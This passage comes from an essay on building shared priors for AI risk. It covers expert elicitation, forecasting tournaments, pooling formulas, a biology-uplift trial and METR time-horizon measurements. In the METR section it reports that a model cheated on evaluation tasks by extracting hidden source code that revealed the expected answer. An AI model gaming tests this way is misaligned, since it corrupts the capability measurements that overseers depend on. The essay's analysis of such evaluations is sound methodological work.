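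RIO closely resembles the detached observer behind a consensus prior. But RIO has heard everything the experts discussed, so RIO's probability can serve as a prior only for evidence that was in neither the dossier nor the discussion.

The method depends heavily on good records. The group's 20% looks low, because only one expert had privately given that outcome less than 25%. O'Hagan says he questioned the figure and the group had reasons for keeping it, but nobody wrote them down, and he admits that a reader will rightly wonder whether it is defensible. He also advises organisers to invite experts who will listen to others, and to ask people with very firm opinions for a written statement instead. In a dispute over human extinction, that would exclude many of the people whose disagreement needs resolving, and they might not accept a RIO that moderate experts had agreed on without them.

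Extinction estimates also involve very small probabilities, which people judge badly. O'Hagan asked people on one of his courses how long a taxi driver should allow for a trip to Heathrow Airport. Some first gave a time they were 95% confident the trip would not exceed, and others first gave a time they were "almost sure" it would not exceed. Both groups answered about 90 minutes on average. This was one small sample, but if people give the same answer for 95% confidence and near certainty, they will struggle to tell a 5% risk from a 0.1% risk. The Sheffield method avoids this problem by asking about medians and quartiles. That works for a rate of illness, which can take many values, but extinction either happens or doesn't, so there is no middle value to ask about.

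### The informed technical community

In the late 1980s, two large studies of the earthquake hazard at the same nuclear plants in the eastern United States produced mean estimates that were far apart, although their medians were closer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission attributes the difference to how each study collected and combined its experts' judgements. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) then spent four years on guidelines for such studies, which it published in 1997. *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (Ake, Munson and colleagues, 2018) gives a later version.

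A SSHAC study is meant to represent the centre, body and range of the views of the informed technical community. An NRC glossary calls this community a "hypothetical construct". Its members all know the data the project has assembled, so a poll of real specialists would not reveal their views. The people running the study have to work out how opinion would be distributed if every specialist had studied the same material. They need the whole distribution, so the experts do not have to reach a consensus.

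The guidelines give the experts separate roles. Proponents argue for a particular model, evaluators weigh all the models, including any they have championed themselves, and integrators combine the evaluations. The distinction is hard to maintain, as the NRC learned from a study of ground motion in 2004. The experts kept acting as proponents because they weren't jointly responsible for the final model, so later projects gave a larger team that responsibility. The most demanding studies hold at least three workshops, and independent reviewers follow the whole process. Evaluators must not include a model just to look broad-minded, or give a tiny weight to one they consider completely unsupported. By that standard, an expert on AI shouldn't offer an estimate of 1% merely to show humility.

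Two projects give some idea of how well the procedure works. In 1996, ten experts estimated the volcanic hazard at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the proposed site of a nuclear waste store. A panel of eight repeated the analysis from scratch and finished in 2008. According to the NRC, the two distributions were very similar, despite twelve years of new data and methods. The similarity is encouraging, but six of the eight had served on the first panel. In Switzerland, a study of four nuclear plants produced a higher average hazard than earlier studies, and its sponsor blamed the procedure for accumulating uncertainties. A detailed comparison traced most of the increase to mistakes in the earlier studies. Neither case shows that the estimated hazards were correct. The NRC accepts that nobody can realistically prove that a study has captured the full range of defensible interpretations, so confidence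 has to come from the rigour of the process and the reviewers' verdict.

Experts in these fields can, however, get much of what they need from data. Seismologists have catalogues of past earthquakes and recordings of ground motion from around the world. The second Yucca Mountain panel asked for new boreholes to investigate magnetic anomalies, and the Department of Energy drilled them. The British health panel had to judge only one of three factors, because existing data supplied the other two, the current rate of illness and the projected number of people over 85. The NRC tells analysts to use judgement only for the uncertainty that remains after they have collected and analysed the data. It bases this advice partly on the Swiss study, in which experts had to judge properties of the ground that more measurements would have determined.

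Xing and Morrow (2024), in *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities*, note that expert judgement is often needed when data are sparse or do not apply. This is true of AI risk, since there is no record of smaller AI catastrophes to extrapolate from and no measurement that would show whether people can control a superhuman system. But a SSHAC study also requires a database that defines what it means to be informed, and people who disagree about AI risk would first have to agree on what belongs in it.

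### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Some of the 169 participants were experts on particular dangers, and the others were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

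The organisers could not wait until 2100 to score forecasts, and nobody would be alive to score a correct forecast of extinction, so for these questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's answers. Researchers had tested it on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, where it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives the tournament's estimates of the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

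| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The groups also disagreed about other dangers. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gave the totals for all causes in a podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Experts put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and superforecasters put it at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 20% and 9%. The experts' estimate was six times the superforecasters' for extinction, but only about twice as high for catastrophe.

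Months of argument changed few participants' minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others. A 2023 project in which concerned and sceptical people debated AI at greater length also produced very little convergence. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the tournament the most elaborate and best-executed exercise of its kind, but they use its results to argue that such forecasts are unreliable. They found that the forecasters had mostly relied on speculation instead of quantitative models. In one scenario, an AI system accidentally wiped out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. In another, AI systems looked for resources in space and left people alone.

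This failure to converge is some evidence that more discussion won't settle the matter. It is weaker evidence against reaching a consensus prior, because the tournament set people a different task. It rewarded them for forecasting well and persuading others, whereas O'Hagan's groups agree on what an impartial observer (RIO) should believe while still disagreeing among themselves. The tournament's results don't show whether the same people could have agreed on RIO's view.

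### Two ways to pool

Anyone who wants a single number from people who disagree has to pool their answers by a formula. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that one AI expert holds the upper-quartile estimate of 12% and another holds the lower-quartile estimate of 0.25%. Linear pooling takes an average of the probabilities, with equal weights unless there is a reason for others:

(12% + 0.25%) / 2 = 6.1%

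The alternative is the geometric mean of odds, which Freitas-Groff used to combine reference classes. A probability of 12% is odds of 0.136, and 0.25% is odds of 0.00251, so the pooled odds are

√(0.136 × 0.00251) = 0.0185

which is a probability of 1.8%.

The odds for 6.1% are 3.5 times the odds for 1.8%, so the choice of formula moves the prior slightly more than the worrying test result in the earlier example, which had a likelihood ratio of 3. The choice matters less when the estimates are closer together. For example, the two groups' medians, 3% and 0.38%, pool to 1.7% by the linear rule and 1.1% by the geometric one. As with the reference classes, the choice matters far more when an estimate is close to zero.

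The linear and geometric rules are each consistent in a way that the other isn't. The geometric rule gives the same answer whether the experts update before or after pooling. If both experts accept a likelihood ratio of 3 for the test result, the geometric rule gives 5.3% in either order, while the linear rule gives 14.9% if they update first and 16.4% if they pool first. The geometric rule is therefore convenient for a consensus prior, because the author pools the opinions before presenting the evidence, and nobody can object that the opposite order would have changed the answer.

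The linear rule does better when a risk has several parts. Suppose the worried expert's 12% consists of 11% for extinction through loss of control over AI and 1% for extinction through deliberate misuse, while the doubtful expert's 0.25% consists of 0.01% and 0.24%. Linear pooling gives 5.5% and 0.6%, which add up to its 6.1% for extinction as a whole. The geometric rule gives 0.35% and 0.49%, which add up to 0.84%, less than half of the 1.8% it gives for the whole. An author who used the geometric rule could therefore halve the estimate by asking about the parts separately. O'Hagan cites Simon French's finding that no fixed pooling rule can meet two reasonable consistency requirements at once, so a more sophisticated formula is unlikely to remove the problem.

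### A number that nobody holds

Neither expert believes either of the pooled figures, 1.8% and 6.1%. O'Hagan thinks the status of such a number is unclear, because a probability should express some person's uncertainty. This matters when combining the risks from two hazards, because somebody has to judge whether learning about one should change the estimate for the other. Experts in a Sheffield workshop can ask what RIO would think. Pooled numbers don't represent any person's judgement, so the organiser has to impose an answer.

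However, a consensus prior does not have to be anyone's belief. Its author may privately reject it, and RIO is fictional. But a detached observer must have a reason to accept it. It is not enough that a formula produced 1.8%, since another formula produced 6.1%.

One can test a pooled number by asking what the observer would have to believe about the two experts to reach it. If the observer believes that one of them has the right probability but can't tell which, the linear result of 6.1% is correct, for the same reason as with reference classes. To get 1.8% from a weighted average, the observer must give the sceptical expert a weight of 87% and the worried one 13%. An author who proposes 1.8% therefore has to explain why the sceptical expert deserves so much more trust, or present the number openly as a compromise. A worried reader might accept the compromise for the duration of an argument,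 but could reasonably deny that it is impartial.

The weights could come from the quality of the arguments, as they do for RIO, or from the experts' past performance.

### Choosing experts by their track record

Roger Cooke's method, a well-established alternative to the Sheffield framework, gives more weight in the pooled result to experts who do better on test questions whose answers the organiser already knows. According to O'Hagan, studies have found that these weights perform better than equal ones. But the studies set the weights using some of the test questions and scored the method on the others, so they did not check it on the quantities the experts had been brought in to judge. Finding test questions that resemble AI extinction would be a further problem.

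The Forecasting Research Institute ran a similar check on its own tournament. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that 38 of the 172 questions now have known outcomes, including questions on nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI progress. The full report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, covers outcomes known by mid-2025 and finds that superforecasters and domain experts performed about equally well overall. These results therefore give little reason to weight the superforecasters' 0.38% above the experts' 3%. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that any trust in the tournament's estimates should go to the superforecasters, because earlier research found that subject experts forecast less well. The later results do not support that preference,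 at least on these questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that even a very long track record would not reveal who exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they judge, with these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability, and G does the same but never goes below 1%. They would each need to make about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of a better logarithmic score, which penalises forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, they would need about a trillion.

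This is because G's habit matters only for the 1% of events whose true probability is below 1%. If ε is G's minimum of 0.01, F's expected advantage in the logarithmic score is about ε on those events, and so about ε² across all events. Luck makes the scores vary by far more than that. The number of forecasts needed to detect this advantage grows as 1/ε⁴, which is a hundred million. With the Brier score, the advantage is only about ε³, so the number needed grows as 1/ε⁶.

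The calculation assumes that F and G judge different events, so luck affects each one's score separately. In a tournament, everyone can answer the same questions, and most of that luck cancels out when the organisers compare scores. On Narayanan and Kapoor's other assumptions, the number needed under the logarithmic score then drops to around a hundred thousand, because F and G score identically whenever the true probability is above 1%. If the organisers could ask only about events with probabilities below 1%, roughly a thousand would be enough. Both numbers are still much larger than 38, but they are no longer absurd.

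A larger disagreement is easier to test. Suppose experts give each of a hundred independent events a 3% chance and superforecasters give each 0.38%. If none of the events happens, the likelihood ratio is 14 in favour of the superforecasters. The main obstacle is therefore the lack of a hundred events that resemble extinction by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point persuasively by imagining an accurate election forecaster who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody would take the announcement seriously, because skill at forecasting elections is no evidence of skill at forecasting alien landings.

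Scoring rules might also affect what people report. Under a logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives a probability of zero to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, and Narayanan and Kapoor think this encourages people to report the higher end of their range. They make a milder claim in a footnote, that the rule rewards reporting the mean of the range, which can be well above the median. But the mean is the correct answer for a single event. If someone thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%, their probability for the event is 0.505%, so they aren't exaggerating when they report it.

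### Who counts as an expert

If track records can't settle who should be on the panel, the organiser must choose by another criterion, and that choice can affect the result. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in machine learning. More than three quarters agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Their other answers fell into two clusters. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving system, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People in the other saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

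The respondents who were least concerned also knew least about the ideas behind the concern. One of these ideas is instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. In the detailed results, 63% of respondents had never heard of the term or had only heard of it. This can't be reconciled with the abstract's figure that only 21% had heard of it. Field infers that people who communicate about AI safety should start by explaining its basic concepts. This assumes that learning the arguments makes people worried, but worried people may also seek out the arguments, and it is hard to separate these explanations using a survey taken at one time.

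The sample is also a weak guide to the whole field. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and about ten of the respondents (9%) were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship. Still, the pattern creates a problem for anyone choosing a panel, because the most concerned respondents knew slightly less than others about practical machine learning. An organiser who requires knowledge of the safety literature will therefore tend to get a more worried panel than one who requires engineering experience, though both requirements sound reasonable.

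Narayanan and Kapoor suggest other selection effects, all of which would raise the estimates. Many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and concern about existential risk may draw people to forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons the estimates might be too low because they think that, in policy, people who want restrictions on AI bear the burden of justifying their numbers. But anyone building a consensus prior has to consider errors in both directions, because a skeptic's estimate also needs justification.

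A much larger panel still has these difficulties. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) consulted 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Over three rounds, the experts judged how severe the harm from each of 24 AI risks would be in the next five years. Assuming organisations and governments carry on as they are, the panel gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. Assuming they adopt practical countermeasures, it still gave five risks a chance above 10%, and all 24 a chance above 5%.

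These numbers concern a much milder event than the tournament's do, although they look far more alarming. "Catastrophic" here means, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and a single severe hurricane can cause losses that large. The risks also overlap. A biological weapon designed with the help of AI could count both as misuse and as a dangerous capability, so a reader can't combine the 24 figures as if they were for separate hazards. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time would be 85%, which the study does not claim.

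The answer format may have raised the figures too. The experts spread their probability over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and psychologists have found that people tend to divide probability somewhat evenly among the categories they are shown. When O'Hagan asked people on a course to forecast China's medal total at the next Olympics, those who saw the lowest category split in two gave it 10.4% in total, while those who saw it whole gave it 7.7%. The sample was again small, but an even spread over five levels would put 20% on a catastrophe, close to the panel's average of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues warn that their figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. The 95% interval around the 21.5%, from 16.9% to 26.4%, describes the uncertainty in the panel's average, not how far apart the individual experts were.

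The study is better suited to ranking the risks than to setting a prior for extinction. The experts put much of their probability on both the middle and the top of the severity scale. Saeri and colleagues interpret this as uncertainty about how large the harm would be, rather than whether there would be any. That uncertainty is greatest at the top of the scale, which matters most for estimating extinction risk, because the top category includes both two million deaths and eight billion.

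### A published starting point

Karger accepts that nobody knows how to get reliable estimates of very small probabilities from people, and that the tournament's numbers may be too high or too low. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, he defends publishing them because people who debate policy already assume the risk is large enough to matter, but rarely state the number they have in mind. With a "reference set of probabilities", a critic can say they are much more or less concerned than the participants, and explain what the participants missed. He compares this to the surveys of professional forecasters that have tracked expectations about inflation since the 1960s.

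This is close to the purpose of a consensus prior, and most of Narayanan and Kapoor's objections don't rule it out, since a number can be a useful starting point for an argument without being accurate enough to justify a law. One objection still applies. They expect that once the medians are public, future forecasters will start from them and adjust only slightly, especially under reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for guessing what others will say. Later estimates could then converge without any new evidence. Inflation forecasters face a similar temptation, but their forecasts can eventually be checked against official figures.

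Estimates from before the first medians became public avoid that problem, and their age also helps authors avoid counting evidence twice. Participants in the tournament stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so an author can present everything that later systems have done as new evidence. An author who starts from the pooled 1.8% and wants to argue for 10% needs evidence since that date with a combined likelihood ratio of 6. An author who starts from the linear 6.1% needs a ratio of 1.7.

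## Priors for capability estimates, where test data exist

Much of the evidence about AI since October 2022 comes from tests of what the systems can do. With enough test results, people's estimates will converge even if they start far apart. Medical statisticians worked out decades ago how to tell whether there are enough results, using two priors instead of one.

### Sceptical and enthusiastic priors

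In 1989 the statisticians Robert Kass and Joel Greenhouse commented on a trial of a heart-lung machine for newborns. They proposed analysing such trials under a "community of priors", a range of starting opinions like that among the doctors who will read the result. They thought the purpose of a trial was to bring people with diverse opinions to the same conclusion.

The two most important priors in this community are the sceptic's, centred on no effect, and the enthusiast's, centred on the effect that supporters of the treatment hope for. In 1994, David Spiegelhalter and colleagues described a standard way to set the widths, based on the effect that the trial was designed to detect. The sceptic gives a 5% chance to an effect at least that large, and the enthusiast gives a 5% chance to no benefit.

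The investigators analyse the same data under both the sceptic's and the enthusiast's priors. They can claim that the treatment works if even the sceptic should now think a benefit very probable, and they can give up on it if even the enthusiast should no longer expect one. If only the enthusiast is convinced that it works, that conclusion may come mostly from the prior rather than the data.

The two sides only have to agree that reasonable opinion lies somewhere between the two priors. They don't have to reason from the same starting point, as they would with a single consensus prior. But a small trial will often support neither claim.

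### A trial of AI help in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, help novices with the kind of laboratory work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Many people who study AI risk worry about this capability. The trial used a virus that does not cause disease.

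The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, worked without human guidance for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet with language models blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

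The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed it. The ratio of the AI group's rate to the internet group's is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So few people succeeded that two more successes in the AI group would have raised the ratio to 1.18.

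Subject experts and superforecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. That would have meant about 21 successes in the AI group, but there were only four. The researchers had also overestimated the rates, planning the trial around 40.4% and 18.8%. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results favoured AI slightly. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, including cell culture (68.8% against 55.3%), although none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. For all but one of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. To use more of this information, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks after the planned analysis proved too weak. They estimated that AI makes success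 on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The paper's Bayesian model uses a "weakly informative" prior, which rules out absurd values but otherwise leaves the data to determine the answer. The paper does not give the prior's numbers, so readers have to look for them in the published code. The sensitivity analysis usefully compares four model structures, but it doesn't show what a determined sceptic or enthusiast should conclude.

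### What the sceptic and the enthusiast should conclude

A rough calculation can fill this gap using the logarithm of the risk ratio, which treats halving and doubling the chance of success as equally large effects. On this scale, the published interval corresponds approximately to a normal distribution centred on the logarithm of 1.42, with a standard deviation of 0.32. This approximation gives an 86% chance that AI helps at all, close to the 85.5% that Hong and colleagues report.

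Suppose the sceptic's prior has its centre at 1 (no effect) and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the enthusiast's has its centre at 3 and a standard deviation of 0.4. With normal distributions, Bayes' rule takes a weighted average of the prior's centre and the data's centre, and each weight is one divided by the squared standard deviation. The trial has a weight of 9.6, the sceptic's prior 25 and the enthusiast's prior 6.25. For the sceptic, the average is

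(25 × log 1 + 9.6 × log 1.42) / (25 + 9.6) = 0.097

which is a ratio of 1.10. The last column of the table shows what would happen if researchers collected ten times as much data and got the same estimate.

| | Before the trial | After the trial | With ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 1.00 (0.68 to 1.48) | 1.10 (0.79 to 1.54) | 1.32 (1.11 to 1.58) |
| Enthusiast | 3.00 (1.37 to 6.57) | 1.91 (1.17 to 3.12) | 1.49 (1.22 to 1.80) |

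The trial brings the sceptic and the enthusiast much closer together but does not settle anything by the rule for clinical trials. The sceptic now gives a 72% chance that AI helps, which is too low to claim that it does. The enthusiast now gives a 42% chance that AI at least doubles success, down from 84%, which is still too high to rule out such a large effect. Hong and colleagues write that their interval excludes effects above 2.6-fold, but the enthusiast still gives those a 10% chance.

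These priors are fairly strong. The sceptic's has 2.6 times the weight of the trial, so an opponent can reasonably ask what evidence the sceptic has that is worth more than two such trials. Spiegelhalter's convention gives weaker priors, based on the ratio the trial was designed to detect, about 2.15. With those priors, the sceptic's estimate of the ratio after the trial is 1.27 and the enthusiast's is 1.62. Even then, the sceptic is only 81% sure that AI helps, and the enthusiast gives a 22% chance that it at least doubles success.

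With ten times the data, the original sceptic would be 99.9% sure that AI helps, and the enthusiast would give only a 0.1% chance that it doubles success, so both claims would pass. Reaching that certainty would take many more tasks, not just 1,530 people doing the same five. The published interval covers a new task as well as new people, so its width also depends on how much the effect of AI varies from task to task.

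The calculation has two other weaknesses. It counts a small amount of prior opinion twice, because the interval already includes the study's own prior. It also relies on the pooled estimate, which Hong and colleagues had not registered in advance as their main result. If the main outcome's ratio of 0.79 is used instead, the sceptic ends at 0.98 and the enthusiast at 2.0. The enthusiast's result barely changes, although the pooled estimate suggests that AI helps and the main outcome suggests that it does not, because the main outcome is too imprecise to have much influence.

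These results all concern models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, since models, tools and users' skills keep changing. Anyone estimating the effect of a newer model could start from these posteriors but would have to widen them, and probably move them upwards.

### Time horizons and a prior that nobody intended

Software tasks are much cheaper to run than laboratory trials, so there is far more data on them. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, summarises the results as a time horizon. A system's time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing.

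METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a system can work alone for two hours, or that it has a 50% chance of completing every two-hour task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

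METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to a system's successes and failures. The chance of completing a task of length t is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the time horizon and β is the slope, which describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The slope matters most when a system passes nearly everything in the test suite. Suppose a system completes 80% of four-hour tasks and the suite contains nothing longer. Its horizon is then 8 hours if β is 2, 16 hours if β is 1, and 40 hours if β is 0.6. The test results are the same in each case.

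In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) describes a mistake that had affected the slope. The fitting procedure subtracted a penalty proportional to β² from the log-likelihood, which pulled every slope towards zero. This penalty is equivalent to a normal prior centred at zero, because Bayes' rule in logarithmic form adds the log of the prior to the log-likelihood, and the log of such a prior is a constant minus a multiple of β². METR had therefore been using a prior that favoured shallow curves without intending to.

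A setting called C controls the strength of the penalty, which is equivalent to a prior whose width grows with the square root of C. METR corrected C from 10 to 100,000, making the prior a hundred times wider. It is still formally a prior, but it is now too wide to have any practical effect. The correction lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%.

Removing the prior was not clearly the best choice, though. The note's author thought pulling each model's slope towards the average for all models might make sense. To test this, the author left out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted the curve to the rest, and checked how well it predicted the missing results. The predictions kept improving as the pull became stronger and were best when every model had the same slope. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a common slope gives a horizon of about 8.4 hours instead of 12.

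People who disagree about the prior for the slope can therefore settle the matter by checking which version predicts better. But predicting the tasks in the suite well does not guarantee good estimates for longer tasks, and other reasonable choices also change the result. When the author replaced Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with perfect scores, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because a few failures on easy tasks no longer flattened the fitted curve. Using only METR's private tasks gave an estimate of 7 hours 11 minutes. The author considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of the modelling choices.

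### Where the long tasks run out

The suite has 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or longer. Only five take 16 hours or longer, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR (2026) reported in January that it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks and had estimated the rest.

Under the Beta rule used earlier for inventions, five test results can leave most of a large disagreement in place. Suppose a sceptic's prior is equivalent to one success and nine failures, and an enthusiast's to nine successes and one failure. Their initial estimates of the chance that a system passes a task are 10% and 90%. If the system then passes four of five independent tasks, their estimates for the next task are 33% and 87%. If it instead passes 160 of 200, they are 77% and 80%.

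To put an upper limit on what a system can do, testers also need tasks that it fails. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in AI progress in early 2026 could have been a statistical artefact. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, the interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, and METR posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

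The next difficulty was deciding what counted as a success. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
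|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Far outside the reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust, but it still concluded that the model was not far ahead of the best existing systems. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which served much the same purpose as a prior.

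Opus 4.6 came out in February with a time horizon of about 12 hours. If horizons double every four months, a leading model in June should have a horizon of about 24 hours. Suppose both sides accept 24 hours as the centre of a prior, with a standard deviation equal to a factor of two. Counting cheating as failure then gives a posterior of about 15 hours, and excluding it gives about 28. These estimates differ by a factor of less than two, whereas METR's differ by a factor of six.

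Most of this agreement comes from the prior, which has 86% of the weight when the cheating attempts are left out. The 28-hour figure is therefore weak evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol. The calculation is also crude, because the interval from 13 to 11,400 hours is too lopsided for a normal approximation to fit well. A person who doubts that the trend will continue also has no reason to accept the prior.

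METR has since extended its tests in an update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, but they suggest that the longer tasks allow METR to measure capabilities well beyond its earlier limit of 16 hours.

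The update also included tasks that require judgement, and the models did worse on those. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, but its staff didn't find any of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Which capability questions allow a shared prior

People can agree on a shared prior most easily when test data will soon outweigh it. For example, testers can give a model hundreds of two-hour programming tasks and score them automatically. The model passes some and fails others, and any prior that allows for both results will lead to much the same estimate. A sceptic can therefore start from an enthusiast's prior, or from one in between, with little effect on the final estimate.

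The laboratory trial is a harder case because each result takes weeks of human work and few people succeed. But the two sides can at least agree on what further data would bring their estimates together. The forecasts that experts and superforecasters made before the trial are also a natural source for the prior. Those forecasts were too high, which is a good reason to give the next set a wider spread.

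Agreement is harder when the question concerns ordinary work instead of tests. A Russian-language news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives OpenAI's figures for research tasks inside the company. Its AI agents complete 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. The current rates imply that the agents complete half of the tasks at a length of around three hours. The reported horizon on METR's tests is about a week, which is more than ten times as long if a working week is 40 hours.

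Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such figures prove the time horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He is right that forecasts of useful work should give these data a lot of weight. But these figures and the time horizons measure different things. METR times people who are new to a project and take longer than the project's own staff would. OpenAI also warns that its employees may hand over different tasks as the models improve. A prior for real work should therefore be much wider than one for test tasks, and centred lower.

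The other requirement is that both sides can examine the data. On 5 November METR published an investigation of AI research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main estimate, that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, to avoid helping competitors. An outsider can combine a prior with the published interval, but can't check much of METR's explanation.

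### From an agreed capability to a risk

Suppose everybody agrees, after more trials, that AI makes novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed at laboratory tasks. To estimate how much risk AI adds, they also need to know how likely a disaster would be without it. One person might put the yearly chance that novices start a deadly outbreak with a virus they built at 1 in 100,000, and another at 1 in 1,000. If AI raises this chance in the same proportion, it adds 0.0004 percentage points for the first person and 0.04 for the second.

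The sceptic's and the enthusiast's estimates of the added risk differ by a factor of a hundred, and further testing would hardly narrow that gap. With ten times the data, their capability estimates would be 1.32 and 1.49, a difference that would change the added risk by a factor of only about 1.5.

The assumption of equal proportion can also be disputed. Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues did not have to acquire materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into a complete project. If those steps stop nearly all novices, AI help with the tasks it tested adds almost nothing to the risk, but if AI helps with those steps too, it could add far more risk than the trial suggests.

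There is the same gap between time horizons and estimates of extinction risk. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that we can learn almost nothing from METR's benchmark about whether AI will replace most knowledge workers or threaten human survival. That goes too far, because a system that could not carry out long tasks would be much less dangerous, but most of the argument about risk does not depend on these measurements. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts METR's finding about Anthropic and expects that AI will probably kill everyone if it comes to improve itself as quickly as a simple extrapolation suggests. A reader can accept the finding but reject his conclusion, which depends on whether people could control such systems.

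Agreeing on a capability estimate narrows disagreement about risk more when the model lacks the capability. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, and anyone who accepts this can set aside, for that model, the risks that require full automation. Once a model has a capability, the risk depends on how the model would use it. METR regarded capability as the more important limit on the risk of losing control of current models, but expected the models' goals and behaviour to matter more as capabilities improve.

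## What goes wrong when people lack shared data or read it differently

Two people can reach similar estimates of an AI system's capability after seeing test results and still disagree widely about its risk. More evidence ends a dispute only under certain conditions. Mathematicians have worked out some of these conditions, and disputes over AI risk often don't meet them.

### When data outweigh the prior

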